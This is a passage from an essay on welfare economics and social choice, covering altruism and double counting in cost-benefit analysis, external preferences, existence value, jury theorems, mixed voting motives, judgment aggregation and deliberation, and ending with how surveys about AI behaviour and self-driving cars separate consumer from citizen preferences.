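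In the park example, with a = 0.5 and three residents, the multiplier is 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2. If each resident pays 30, their private net gains are 0, −10 and −20, which add up to −30. Counting altruism doubles the total to −60, so the park fails by more than before.

| Private benefit | Benefit including concern for others' benefits | Net gain including concern for others' net gains |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 45 | −15 |
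| 20 | 40 | −20 |
| 10 | 35 | −25 |
| Total: 60 | Total: 120 | Total: −60 |

The middle column shows the mistake an analyst makes when a survey covers only benefits. The total includes residents' pleasure that their neighbours can use the park, but not their regret that the neighbours have to pay for it. That total of 120 exceeds the cost of 90, so the park passes even though all three residents would rather not have it. An analyst can avoid this mistake by leaving altruism out or by including it in both benefits and costs. According to Nyborg, contingent valuation surveys often don't tell respondents what others will pay, because a person who is thinking only of herself doesn't need that information.

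The result also requires people to spread their concern evenly. Suppose a rule brings two people 10 each and costs a third person 15, for a private total of 5. If both winners give the loser's net gain a weight of 0.5, and no one has any other concern for others, each winner's value drops to 2.5 and the total becomes −10. If each winner paid the loser 7.5, each winner would still gain 2.5, the loser would break even, and the total would be 5 again. The negative total reflects how much the winners mind leaving the loser uncompensated, which the potential-compensation test does not count.

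### Concern for safety alone

People may care more about one part of their neighbours' lives than about their neighbours' overall welfare. Suppose the town is considering a barrier along a dangerous road instead of a park. The barrier also costs 90, each resident would again pay 30, and the residents value their own safety at 30, 20 and 10. Each resident also values a neighbour's safety half as much as that neighbour does, but doesn't care how much money the neighbour has left.

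The barrier's benefits now come to 120, as in the middle column of the table, but this time 120 is correct. Nobody regrets what the neighbours pay, so the analyst has left nothing out. After paying 30 each, the residents value the outcome at 15, 10 and 5, so all three want the barrier.

Several economists have worked out when altruism cancels in this way. Theodore Bergstrom showed that the private total gives the right answer for people who care about others' welfare as those others see it. Beeson and colleagues build their measure of citizens' willingness to pay on a later version of his model. Michael Jones-Lee applied the reasoning to safety and found that concern for other people counts in full only when it is confined to their safety. Kenneth McConnell used a similar distinction for natural resources. Concern for others adds to a forest's value when it is a wish for them to be able to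 enjoy the forest, whatever else they might prefer to have, but not when it is only a wish for them to be better off.

Economists call concern only for another person's safety paternalistic, because it can override that person's own choices. A man who would rather keep his 30 than have the barrier is worse off in his own judgment if he has to pay for it, even if his neighbours are pleased that he is safer. Counting their concern changes the total, but doesn't establish that they are entitled to have it count towards making him pay.

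A survey cannot easily distinguish concern for other people's safety from concern for their overall welfare. Someone who offers $10 to protect the neighbours from floods may want them to be safe, or may want them to be better off and assume they will get the protection free. In the first case the analyst should count the full $10, while in the second the analyst should also ask how the respondent feels about the neighbours' share of the cost.

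### Preferences about other people's lives

The formula for altruism also applies to ill will, for which a is negative. If each of the three residents dislikes the others so much that a is −1, the multiplier is 1 − 2 = −1, and the park's private total of −30 becomes +30. The park passes because two of the residents lose money on it and their neighbours take pleasure in those losses.

Racial segregation is a harder case, and Sagoff used it himself. Suppose a town of 100 is deciding whether to ban its ten black residents from the park. Each of the 90 white residents would pay 2 to keep them out, and each black resident would pay 15 for the right to go in. The ban is worth 180 to the white residents and costs the black residents 150, so an analyst who counts every preference would recommend it by a margin of 30.

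In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin proposed a way to exclude such amounts. He distinguished personal preferences, which concern a person's own enjoyment of goods and opportunities, from external preferences, which concern what other people should have or do. He argued that utilitarianism appeals to people because it seems to treat everyone as an equal, but that counting external preferences makes a person's chance of getting what he wants depend partly on how much others respect or like him. Excluding external preferences removes the white residents' 180 from the sum and leaves the black residents' 150.

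But the white residents might say that they enjoy the park more when everyone there is white, which sounds like a personal preference. Dworkin anticipated this reply. He thought that some personal preferences depend so closely on prejudice that neither a person nor a voting system could separate the two. This was one of his reasons for arguing that people should have rights that a majority's preferences can't override.

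In an article of the same year, Harsanyi proposed a narrower exclusion, covering only antisocial preferences such as sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He argued that utilitarians care about a person's wishes out of goodwill towards him, and that this goodwill can't require them to help him hurt someone else. This excludes the white residents' preference if it comes from hatred, whether they describe it as a wish about others or about their own enjoyment. It is harder to apply to a segregationist who sincerely believes that separation is good for everyone. Harsanyi could reply that the man's preference rests on false beliefs and so shouldn't count, because he wanted to count only the preferences people would have if they knew the facts and reasoned carefully. Dworkin can exclude the preference without examining the man's motives or beliefs, because it is about where other people may go.

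Dworkin accepted that his exclusion also removes benevolent preferences. In one of his examples, a town must choose between a swimming pool and a theatre, and some people who don't swim prefer the pool because they admire athletes. Dworkin thought that counting their preference would give swimmers an unfair advantage, because each swimmer would benefit from his admirers' preferences as well as his own. The public-spirited resident in the park survey gave her neighbours the same double weight. Harsanyi's narrower exclusion keeps benevolent preferences, and so keeps the double counting, though he later came to favour excluding all external preferences.

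When people care equally about everyone's welfare, leaving their altruism out of the sum doesn't change the decision, because it cancels out. Leaving it out matters when people care about something other than what their neighbours want for themselves. Sugden (2005), in *Coping with Preference Anomalies in Cost–Benefit Analysis*, gives the example of an able-bodied person who would pay his share of the cost of wheelchair ramps in public buildings, though he might give nothing to a charity that builds them. This person thinks society ought to want the ramps. Suppose the ramps cost 1,000, five wheelchair users would pay 100 each, and 1,000 other residents would pay 1 each because they think public buildings should be open to everyone. The benefits are 1,500 if the other residents' payments are counted, so the ramps pass, but only 500 if they are excluded, so the ramps fail.

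An exclusion that keeps out moral support for segregation therefore also keeps out moral support for wheelchair ramps, unless that support can influence the decision in some other way. Railton (1990), in *Benefit-Cost Analysis As A Source Of Information About Welfare*, argues that considerations of justice often influence decisions by limiting which proposals analysts may consider. Analysts who study a rule on a toxic chemical, for example, exclude from the start options such as deceiving the public about its effects or refusing medical care to people of certain races, so they never calculate what these would save. A town could likewise decide that its public buildings must be accessible and ask the analyst only for the cheapest way to make them so.

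Railton also explains why a price can't determine what justice requires. Policymakers may find it useful to know how much people care about whether a rule is just by their own standards, but they also have to ask what justice requires. The 180 that the white residents would pay shows only how much they care. If policymakers treat justice as a constraint, someone still has to decide what the constraints are, and the residents may disagree about ramps as much as about anything else. But they would be arguing about whether disabled people have a claim to enter the town hall, and neither side could win by being richer.

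### A sum that imitates a market

Sugden would set the limits of cost-benefit analysis without judging which preferences are good or bad. Some economists justify the method as a measure of welfare, and others as an imitation of an ideal political process in which strength of preference counts. Sugden prefers to justify it as an imitation of a competitive market, for cases where no real market exists or the existing one fails. These justifications would lead to the same results if each person had a single preference ordering for all purposes, but they lead to different results when people want one thing as consumers and judge another right as citizens.

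Sugden measures surplus, the most a person would pay on top of the existing terms of a transaction and still agree to it. This definition doesn't require consistent preferences. A person might refuse to sell a mug for less than £10, then five minutes later refuse to pay more than £5 to buy it back. Economists who believe in stable preferences struggle to explain this, but Sugden assumes only that at any given moment the person would rather pay less than more.

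If the amount people say they would pay depends on how they are asked, the analyst has to choose a way of asking. Sugden's rule is to use the closest market analogue, meaning the hypothetical form of payment most like paying in a competitive market. People in markets decide what to buy for themselves, so analysts should ask about costs and benefits to people as individuals. To value a beach, they should ask what visitors would pay to get in rather than what voters would pay in tax to keep it open for everyone. To value protection from ultraviolet light, they might ask what people would pay for sunscreen. For the Dutch commuters, they would use the value of a minute based on the commuters' own route choices, rather than the higher value based on their choices about spending taxes.

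The rule doesn't depend on whether a good is private or public. Varicose-vein surgery is a private good, but an interviewer can ask a citizen's question about it by describing a public health service and asking how much taxpayers should spend to treat more patients. Radio broadcasts are a public good, but an interviewer can ask a consumer's question about them, such as what people would pay for a box that lets them listen.

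The rule also has a practical advantage. If everyone reports only their own benefit, and not a total for society, the analyst can add up the answers. Sugden compares the result to national income, which economists calculate by partly arbitrary conventions, but which is informative because everyone uses the same ones. He doesn't claim that the total determines what officials should do, but people with different moral views can all use it.

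This strongly supports a modest use of the method, but gives little support to approving only the projects that pass, because the total deliberately leaves out the judgment about wheelchair ramps. Miller and colleagues' survey in New Zealand also suggests that interviewers may be unable to keep respondents in the consumer role. Nyborg expects many people to be confused by instructions to think only of themselves, and some to resent them. She also doubts that it would be wise to train people to think more selfishly about nature, since a shared environment depends on people not doing so.

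### Consumer sovereignty or moral sentiments

The economist Daniel Acland has proposed a boundary based on ethics instead of resemblance to a market. He proposes that analysts count preferences only where consumer sovereignty ought to govern, meaning on matters that people's own preferences should decide. Under his test, analysts would clearly count someone's preference about what to eat for lunch, but not their preference about whether a neighbour may use the park.

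Railton's account of consumer sovereignty provides the best argument for counting preferences but not moral judgments in a cost-benefit sum. Railton notes that analysts apply the principle to preferences but not to beliefs. To learn whether a chemical causes cancer, they ask toxicologists rather than average public opinion. But they ask individuals what relief from an illness is worth, because people presumably know more than any expert about their own well-being. That reason doesn't extend to judgments about what a community owes its members. A man may be the best judge of how much he would enjoy a ski resort, but that doesn't give him special knowledge of whether the nation ought to keep the valley wild.

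Acland's limit therefore excludes preferences from the sum wherever the reason for relying on individual preferences no longer applies. This explains why the analyst can count a taste for skiing and ignore a taste for segregation without examining anyone's motives. But before the analysis begins, someone has to decide which matters belong to the individual, and people who disagree about abortion disagree about this. The limit can keep such a question out of the sum, but officials can't use it to answer the question.

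Richard Zerbe has argued for the opposite policy of counting moral sentiments whenever people would pay for them. Leaving them out values them at zero, which is not neutral. The rule that benefited two people by 10 each and cost a third 15 had a private total of 5, but both winners were troubled enough by the loser's position to bring the full total to −10. An analyst who wants to know whether a community would be glad of the rule should use the full total. Zerbe answers the charge of double counting by arguing that the mistake comes from counting people's concern for the winners while ignoring their concern for the losers.

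That answer works for altruism, but it leaves the 180 for segregation in the sum. Zerbe uses the law as the main guide to whose gains count, so a thief's enjoyment of a stolen car isn't a benefit. In a country that has outlawed segregation, white residents' willingness to pay for it would have no more standing than the thief's enjoyment. In Mississippi in 1950, however, the law supported segregation. An analyst who followed it would have counted the 180 and asked the black residents what they could afford to pay for admission, instead of what compensation they would demand for losing a right they already had. If the ten would each have demanded 100, excluding them would have failed the cost-benefit test by 820. An analyst can use the law to choose between these questions, but the result will be unjust if the law is.

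Zerbe's proposal also has the counting problem. He can include what people would sacrifice for a moral cause, as long as everyone reports their own sacrifice under the same assumption about who else will pay. If some people report what they would give alone and others report a fair share, the total has no clear meaning, even for someone who wants it to include moral sentiments.

### The dispute over existence value

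These disagreements all arise over existence value, because people's reasons for paying it are hard to tell apart. The dispute became urgent after the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil off Alaska in 1989. Economists working for the state asked American households, most of which would never see that coast, what they would pay to prevent another such spill. The median answer was about $31, or $2.8 billion for the whole country.

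Peter Diamond and Jerry Hausman, economists whose work Exxon had helped to fund, argued that surveys of what people would pay to prevent environmental losses don't measure economic values at all. Critics cited a study in which people weren't willing to pay significantly more to save 200,000 birds than to save 2,000. A government panel led by Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow, the economist who had answered Kelman, concluded in 1993 that careful surveys could give courts a reasonable starting point for assessing such losses. The panel recommended asking people how they would vote on a proposal at a stated price.

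Nyborg offers a way to explain the bird result without assuming that people answered carelessly. A citizen who imagines paying alone might think that saving even 2,000 birds justifies giving up everything she can spare. She would then offer the same amount for 200,000, because she has no more to give. This could explain the occasional offer of $1,000, but it is less convincing for people who offered much smaller sums. Nyborg suggests that some of them may offer less because they think it unfair for one person to bear so much of the burden. Other writers say that people in such surveys are paying for the satisfaction of supporting a good cause, in which case the number of birds would hardly matter. Nyborg also notes that critics have found faults in the bird study, and that one of them, Michael Hanemann, says people in most surveys do place a higher value on larger benefits.

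The panel's preferred question resembles a ballot, which may also encourage people to answer as citizens, since many think they should vote for what is best for society. The question suggests that everyone will pay, which at least makes people more likely to give answers that an analyst can add up. Other economists defended the same question because it resembles a purchase in a shop, where customers accept or refuse a fixed price.

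The economist Paul Milgrom proposed that analysts exclude values that come from altruism. Nyborg agrees that this would remove the double weight in her two-person example, but she doubts that respondents could separate out those values. The resident who would pay 20 for her own use of the park would also answer 20 when thinking of the most everyone should pay. If an interviewer told her to leave out her concern for others, she wouldn't know what to subtract.

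Double counting is a weaker objection to existence value than it seems. If Sagoff would pay five dollars to save the Indiana bat because other people enjoy watching bats, their enjoyment is already in the total. If he simply takes pleasure in knowing that bats exist, nobody else has reported that pleasure, and the analyst has the same reason to count it as any other. If he thinks it wrong to let a species die out, his five dollars still don't count anyone's benefit twice, because surveys don't record the bat's own benefit. The objection to including them then has to be Sagoff's own, which is that convictions shouldn't be priced at all.

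Sugden's reason for leaving out most existence value is different. He can find no market for the analyst to imitate. Someone who pays for flowers on a relative's grave in a distant town may get no use from them, but this is an ordinary purchase because nobody else wants the flowers there. A tourist can buy a visit to Rwanda's mountain gorillas, but nobody can buy a private share of the gorillas' survival. Sugden accepts that surveys about the gorillas may be valid and informative, and objects only to adding their results to a total that measures something else.

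The strongest argument for including existence value is that analysts who leave it out can underestimate damage. If an oil company spoils a coast that few people visit, counting only fishing and tourism will put the damage close to zero. Officials who rely on that estimate will protect the coast too little, even if millions of people would pay to keep it clean. But a survey figure that mixes pleasure with moral belief could also mislead them.

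Officials can avoid both errors if the analyst reports the total without claiming that it covers everything. Nyborg, in *Project Evaluation with Democratic Decision-Making*, argues that a cost-benefit analysis measures total net willingness to pay, "neither more nor less", and that the moral significance of this number isn't obvious. In her earlier paper, she suggests giving decision-makers physical measures of the environmental effects and a breakdown of who gains and who loses. Railton likewise wants analysts to report how each group would fare, along with the margins of uncertainty. A council could then learn that a dam would bring net benefits of $4 million, mostly to farmers, and would wipe out a species of fish. The council members would still have to decide whether to give up those benefits to save the fish, and explain their reasons.

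## Combining judgments by voting and deliberation

A council that has to choose between a dam and a species of fish will probably end up voting. If each member votes for whatever suits them best, the council is settling a conflict of interests, and the most anyone could ask for is a fair compromise. If each member votes on whether it is right to let the fish die out, they are all answering the same question, and one can ask whether the majority got it right.

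Amartya Sen argued in 1977 that social choice theorists were wrong to use the same framework, taken from Kenneth Arrow, to combine both judgments and interests. He thought it was especially unsuited to combining interests. Elster explains in *The Market and the Forum* (1986) that the framework's standard version uses only each person's ranking of the options, so people can't express how strongly they prefer one to another.

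Suppose a bar wants to stay open until three in the morning. Two residents would each gain 1 from this, while a third, who lives upstairs, would lose 50. A majority vote would approve the later hours by two to one, which is a poor compromise. The council could instead give people votes in proportion to what they stand to gain or lose, so the third resident would cast 50 votes against the others' 2. If everyone votes for their own interest, this rule always picks the option with the larger total gain. It works like cost-benefit analysis, except that somebody has to measure the stakes and can use a measure other than what people can afford to pay.

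Now suppose the council asks the same three residents whether a chemical in the water supply causes cancer. The council has reason to give the third resident's answer more weight if she is a toxicologist who has read the studies, but not if she just badly wants the answer to be no. Judgments can be better or worse informed, so the evidence behind them matters in a way that it doesn't for a wish to sleep at night. This is also why an analyst should average rather than add residents' estimates of what a park is worth to the town.

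### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the French philosopher and mathematician Condorcet proved that a majority can be much more reliable than any of its members. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* describes his theorem, which applies to majority votes between two options, such as guilty and innocent. The theorem assumes that voters are competent, meaning that each has the same probability p, above one half, of choosing the right option. It also assumes that they are independent, meaning that whichever option is right, one voter's mistake doesn't make another's more likely.

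Take three voters who are each right with probability 0.6. The majority is right if all three are right, or if exactly two are, which can happen in three ways:

p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648.

A majority vote's advantage over a single voter is small with three people but grows quickly with more. If each voter's chance of being right (p) is below one half, a larger group is more likely to be wrong than a smaller one.

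| Number of voters | Majority is right if p = 0.6 | Majority is right if p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

Voters rarely meet the independence assumption, because they tend to learn about an issue from the same sources. Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that the assumption fails in perhaps every courtroom. Jurors all hear the same witnesses rather than observing the crime separately, so if those witnesses are mistaken, the jurors will tend to make the same mistake.

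Suppose the evidence points to the right verdict with probability 0.8, and each juror reads it correctly with probability 0.7. One juror can be right by reading good evidence correctly or by misreading bad evidence, so the juror's chance of being right is

0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62.

As the jury grows, the majority becomes almost certain to read the evidence correctly, but its chance of being right never rises above 0.8 because the evidence is misleading with probability 0.2. This example illustrates the fundamental tension between independence and competence that Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016) find in *Jury Theorems*. The jurors' errors are independent only if we take the evidence as given. But when that evidence is misleading, each juror is right with probability 0.3, so a bigger jury is more likely to convict the wrong person.

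Citizen judgments are also difficult because nobody can look up the answer afterwards. Sagoff wanted legislatures to settle public questions by debate and a vote. He thinks citizen judgments can be correct, so he could use the theorem to defend voting, but he would need some reason to believe that citizens are right more often than not and don't all share the same prejudice. Many of the people who voted for segregation had grown up with the same false beliefs, and adding more voters like them would have made the wrong result more certain.

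### Wolff's mixed-motivation problem

Condorcet's voters all answer the same question. In *Democratic Voting and the Mixed-Motivation Problem* (1994), the philosopher Jonathan Wolff considered what happens when some people vote for their own interests and others for the common good. In a hypothetical town of 100 people, a proposed rule would benefit 40 and harm 60. Forty people, half of whom would benefit, think the rule is best for the town as a whole.

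| | Think the rule best for all | Think it isn't | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from the rule | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Lose from the rule | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

Suppose the gainers vote for their own interest and the losers vote for what they think is best for the town. All 40 gainers vote yes, and so do the 20 losers who think the rule is best. The rule passes by 60 to 40, although only 40 people gain from it and only 40 think it is best for the town. It would have failed by 40 to 60 if everyone had voted for their own interest, or if everyone had voted for what they thought was best for the town.

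*Mixed Motives* (Futility Closet, 2024) reports an even stranger example from Wolff. An option benefits 40 percent of voters, and only 20 percent, in equal proportion among gainers and losers, believe it is for the common good. If the gainers again vote for their own interest and the losers vote for what they think is the common good, the option gets 40 percent of the vote from gainers and 12 percent from losers, and wins with 52 percent.

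Wolff says his key assumption is that people who vote morally can be mistaken about what morality requires. One could therefore object that the harm comes from these mistakes rather than from mixed motives. If "best for all" means whatever benefits the majority, the 20 losers who favoured the rule were wrong about how many people it would benefit. Had they counted correctly, all 60 losers would have voted no. The rule could also have passed if everyone had voted selfishly and 20 losers had wrongly expected to gain.

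The objection is right about that case, but a rule can be best for all in a sense other than benefiting most people. Suppose the rule moves money from the 60 richer residents to the 40 poorer ones. Twenty of the richer residents may vote for it because they think it fair, even though they know most people will lose by it. If the 40 poorer residents vote for it only because they gain, the rule passes even though most residents neither gain from it nor think it fair, and nobody has to be mistaken about any fact.

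Real electorates seem to contain both kinds of voter. In *The Common Good and Voter Polarization*, Kendall and Matsusaka (2025) used a model to separate voters' concern for the common good from their conflicting preferences. They estimate that 74 percent of voters on California ballot propositions from 1986 to 2020 gave significant weight to the common good. *Selfish and Cooperative Voting* reports three experiments with real payoffs, in which researchers randomly assigned participants to a majority or a minority group. Members of the majority chose between a policy that was better for themselves and one that was best for society, and self-interest clearly affected their votes.

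The size of the electorate may affect the mixture. In the bottle-law example, a resident with a 1-in-10,000 chance of deciding the result had an expected gain of only 0.0007 from voting for the law. But suppose the law would bring 7 to each of 10,000 people, and she cares about each of the others one-hundredth as much as about herself. The expected value of her vote through its effect on them is about

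10,000 × 7 × 0.01 × 1/10,000 = 0.07,

a hundred times her own expected gain. On a committee of three, the same woman would care mostly about her own 7, because there are only two other people to think of. A largely selfish person may therefore vote for the common good in a national election and for herself at a residents' meeting.

A survey that asks people only whether they support a rule can produce the same 60 to 40 result. It would be safer for an official to ask separately whether they would gain from the rule and whether they think it right for everyone, and to report that 40 percent said yes to each. Respondents may still drift from one question to the other, as many did in the New Zealand water survey, but the official would at least know which question each figure came from.

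### Majorities that contradict one another

Asking people only for their judgments doesn't guarantee a coherent result either. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit (2002) imagine three employees who own their company and must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety measure, such as a guard against electrocution. They agree that the sacrifice is worth making only if the danger is serious, the measure would be effective and the loss of pay is bearable.

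| Question | Employee 1 | Employee 2 | Employee 3 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the danger serious? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Would the guard work? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is the loss of pay bearable? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Should they give up the pay rise? | No | No | No | No |

The majority's judgments are inconsistent even though each employee's are consistent. Two out of three employees accept each premise, but all three reject the conclusion that follows from the premises. If the company votes on the premises and draws the conclusion from them, which List and Pettit call the premise-driven approach, it will buy a guard that none of its employees thought worth the money. Under the conclusion-driven approach, the company votes only on the conclusion and rejects the guard. It then can't defend its decision by appealing to majority opinion on the premises, because a majority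 accepts each premise: that the danger is serious, that the guard is effective and that the cost is bearable.

List and Pettit prove that other voting rules have the same problem. A group might want a procedure that accepts any combination of consistent individual judgments, treats all members alike, and settles every proposition in the same way, using only members' views on that proposition. No such procedure always gives the group a complete and consistent set of judgments. The group has to give something up, usually by ignoring the majority on either the conclusion or one of the premises.

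Whether to follow the majority on the premises or the majority on the conclusion depends partly on which mistake would be worse. Suppose each employee judges each premise correctly with probability 0.8, and all their errors are independent. By Condorcet's arithmetic, a majority is right about each premise with probability 0.896. If all three premises are true and the guard is therefore worth buying, the premise-driven approach approves it about 72 percent of the time (0.896³). A majority vote on the conclusion approves it only 52 percent of the time, because each employee gets all three premises right only 51 percent of the time.

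If exactly one premise is false, though, employees who vote on the premises wrongly buy the guard about 8 percent of the time, compared with 4.5 percent when they vote on the conclusion. Employees who would rather waste some pay than leave a deadly machine unguarded therefore have a reason to vote on the premises.

This reasoning works for the first two premises but not so well for the third. Whether a loss of pay is bearable differs from person to person. Employee 3 may have said no because she couldn't pay her rent after the cut, in which case her two colleagues aren't correcting an error when they outvote her. Her answer is closer to a consumer preference than to a judgment about the company, and it calls for a compromise, such as a smaller pay cut for her.

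### The case for deliberation

The employees might do better to discuss the guard before voting. Employee 1, who doubts that it would work, could learn something from the two who think it would. Exchanging reasons before deciding is called deliberation, and Elster sets out the case for it by contrasting the market with the forum. He accepts that consumers should have the final say over choices that affect only themselves. But political choices also affect other people, who may reasonably object to a decision based on spiteful or poorly formed preferences.

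One of his examples is the fox in the fable who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. The fox dislikes the grapes only because he expected to go without them, yet an official who gave them to somebody else could claim to have respected the fox's preferences. For the same reason, people who have never had a park might tell an interviewer that they have no use for one. Adding up preferences or counting votes leaves such attitudes as they are, but a discussion might change them.

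Elster takes the argument that discussion improves people's preferences from the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas and breaks it into two steps. The first is that nobody in a public debate can argue for a plan just because it would benefit him, so everyone has to offer reasons that appeal to the common good. The second is the psychological claim that people who keep appealing to the common good eventually come to care about it. If they do, they may also protect people who have no vote. Selfish voters might agree to stop dumping rubbish in one another's backyards, but they would have no reason to stop leaving it for future generations.

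Elster is sympathetic to this view but doubts it would work so smoothly in practice. Discussion takes time, and the people willing to spend that time are disproportionately privileged. Some of them may attend because they want power. A meeting open to everyone can therefore give less weight to poor people's opinions than a ballot does. Discussion also usually has to stop before everyone agrees, so a group still needs a way to combine the opinions that remain. Elster concludes that changing people's preferences can supplement aggregation but never replace it.

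He also warns that "a little discussion can be a dangerous thing" if it makes only some people turn to the common good. In the town of 100, the rule fails by 40 to 60 if everyone votes selfishly. Suppose a public meeting then persuades the 60 losers to vote for what they think best for all, but doesn't change how the gainers vote. The rule now passes by 60 to 40, and the selfish residents get their way because the others stopped voting selfishly.

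Group pressure is another danger. The errors of people who think separately may partly cancel out, while people who talk to one another can reinforce a shared bias. Elster would trust a democratic decision more if a minority had voted against it than if it were unanimous, because people sometimes change their minds just to agree with the majority. Discussion can make voters more competent by giving them better evidence, but it can also destroy their independence. If 101 people, each right with probability 0.6, all adopt the first speaker's opinion instead of judging independently, the majority's chance of being right falls from 98 percent to 60 percent.

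People who give public reasons may also fail to see their own private interests in them. Most problems can be solved in several ways, each of which brings some group an extra benefit. A group may sincerely come to believe that its favourite solution is the only one that would serve everybody. Elster suspects such wishful thinking in the economic theories behind the early Reagan administration. So a person who argues from the common good may have a real citizen preference that self-interest has shaped.

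It might be better to let people talk openly about their interests. *Conflict and Self-Interest in Deliberation* argues that some conflicts can't be absorbed into a larger common good without distortion, and treats bargaining, negotiation and voting as legitimate democratic ways to deal with them. A mill worker who is allowed to speak only about the good of the community can't easily tell a meeting what the dust does to his lungs, which the other members need to know. They can use what he wants for himself as evidence of a rule's effects, then give their own judgments about whether the rule is fair.

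### Choosing projects within a budget

People can deliberate at length and still ignore what their conclusions would cost. The respondents who wanted environmental improvements regardless of cost didn't have to say what the country should give up for them. Participatory value evaluation (PVE) is a survey method meant to correct this by having people choose public projects within a fixed budget. Randsdorp (2020), in *Altruistic preferences in the Willingness to Allocate Public Budget approach*, describes it as an online tool that puts citizens in a policymaker's position. They see the options, the pros and cons of each, and constraints such as a limited budget, then advise the government on a particular decision.

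In the county that could afford only two of its four conservation projects, a participatory value evaluation (PVE) would ask each resident to choose the two. Rich and poor residents would each have the same budget to allocate. But because the budget is fixed, their choices can't show whether the county should be spending that much on conservation.

Somebody also has to combine the participants' choices. Suppose three residents each have a budget of 100 for a library costing 60, a playground costing 40 and a bus shelter costing 40. One chooses the library and the playground, another the library and the shelter, and the third the playground and the shelter. Two of the three residents support each project, but the three projects together cost 140. The majority's choices exceed the budget even though each resident kept to it, much as the employees' majority opinions contradicted one another.

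The Dutch company Populytics ran an actual PVE on improvements to the Oude Lijn, the railway between Leiden and Dordrecht. It asked people which investments the government should make and invited them to explain their choices. It also asked what they had mainly considered: the effects on themselves, the effects on people around them, or the collective interest. Tilstra analysed the answers of 3,046 respondents in *For Whose Benefit?* (2024). On average, they said they had considered all three, but the collective interest most. People under 35, residents of South Holland and frequent users of the line reported considering the effects on themselves more than other respondents did.

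People were also more likely to choose a new station if it might be in their own municipality. The reasons they wrote down were mostly about the community, although the pattern looks like self-interest. Tilstra suggests that they knew the area and could see why it needed a station. That may be right, but Elster's point about wishful thinking applies here too, since a person who wants a shorter walk to the train may sincerely believe that the town needs a station.

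Respondents' motives can't be inferred from their choices, since those who said they had considered different effects did not choose different projects. Tilstra thinks this is probably because a project could serve both their own interest and everyone else's. Many respondents also gave no reasons. The study is therefore better evidence of how people describe their motives than of what they would do if their own interest conflicted with the public's.

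Tilstra points out that most respondents had probably never thought about these investments before, and formed their preferences from the information in the survey. A PVE is partly meant to provide that information, since people can't weigh costs they don't know about. But the rest of the population hasn't seen it, and may oppose a plan the respondents recommended.

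## Which kind of preference current surveys about AI behaviour record

Populytics asked its railway respondents whether they had mainly considered themselves, the people around them or the collective interest. Researchers who survey people about AI systems usually don't ask this, so anyone who uses their results has to work out from the survey's design whether people answered as consumers or as citizens. Four questions help:

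1. Whom does the choice affect? If only the respondent will read a chatbot's answer, ranking it gives her no reason to think about anyone else.
2. Who bears the cost? Dutch drivers valued strangers' time far more highly when taxes already collected paid for it than when they had to pay themselves. With chatbots the cost is rarely money. A stricter safety rule might make a chatbot refuse one harmless chemistry question in fifty, which would annoy a chemist and cost a novelist nothing.
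3. Does the respondent judge one answer or a general rule? Imagine a political message that changes the vote of one reader in a thousand. Someone who sees a single copy may reasonably think it harmless, but if a chatbot sends it to ten million people, it changes 10,000 votes.
4. Does anyone ask for reasons? When Dutch researchers did so in their road survey, they learned that one respondent had answered a question about public policy by thinking about their own travel time.

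None of these tests is conclusive. A mill worker can support a general rule for his own sake, and people can give selfless reasons for selfish choices. But an answer is more likely to be a citizen preference if the respondent was judging a rule for everyone, would bear some of its burden, and had to explain why.

### Cars that sacrifice their passengers

Surveys about self-driving cars show how much answers can change with the question. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015) reports six online studies in which American respondents answered questions about crashes where a car must either kill pedestrians or sacrifice its passenger.

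In Study 1, 76 percent of 182 respondents thought it more moral for the car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. When asked how carmakers ought to program cars, on a scale from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimise deaths), they gave a median rating of 85. Study 2 varied the number of pedestrians the car could save. Of its 451 respondents, 23 percent approved of killing the passenger to save one pedestrian, but approval rose with the number of lives saved until it was about as high as in Study 1.

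Study 3 asked 259 people to imagine a car carrying them and another person, in some cases a member of their family. Even with a relative in the car, respondents on average rated it more moral than not for the car to sacrifice its passengers to save pedestrians. But their median likelihood of buying a car that would sacrifice them and their relative was 19 on a scale up to 100, compared with 50 for a car that would protect them even if it killed 10 or 20 pedestrians.

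In Study 4, 267 people divided 100 points among several ways of programming a car, once for how moral each was, once for how comfortable they would be with other people's cars having it, and once for how likely they were to buy it. Programming that kills the passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for both morality and other people's cars, but 33 for the respondent's own car. Bonnefon and colleagues recognise the temptation to free-ride here. The same person is safer as a pedestrian if other people's cars minimise deaths, but safer as a passenger if their own car doesn't.

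The usual remedy for free riding is a law, so Study 5 measured whether 376 people would want one. They again rated the sacrifice as moral (median 70 out of 100), but their average agreement with legally enforcing it was below 50 in every scenario. Agreement was highest for a self-driving car that could save ten people (95 percent confidence interval 33 to 46). They were even less willing to legally require the same sacrifice of human drivers.

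Study 6 asked 393 people about government regulation and about buying a regulated car. Average support for regulation was between 36 and 48, even when respondents imagined that only they would die to save ten pedestrians. Their median likelihood of considering a purchase was 21 if the government regulated the cars and 59 if it did not.

### Approving of an act without wanting a law

Like Sagoff, these respondents would do as consumers what they judge to be wrong. But Sagoff wants the police to enforce the speed limit he breaks, whereas the respondents don't want the law to require the sacrifice they approve of. A regulator who treated the 76 percent as support for a law would have misread what people wanted. A citizen preference concerns a public rule, so the question about the law comes closer to recording one than the question about morality does.

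Free riding doesn't explain the reluctance either. In a crash involving one passenger and ten pedestrians, a person with an equal chance of being any of the eleven dies with probability 10/11 if cars protect their passengers and 1/11 if they minimise deaths. Even a selfish person in that position should want the law, just as the residents who throw their bottles away should want the bottle law.

Study 6 asked respondents to imagine themselves in the car and then asked about regulating it, so they may have answered a citizen's question with a consumer preference. They may also have thought the sacrifice admirable but wrong to compel, as many people think about giving a kidney to a stranger.

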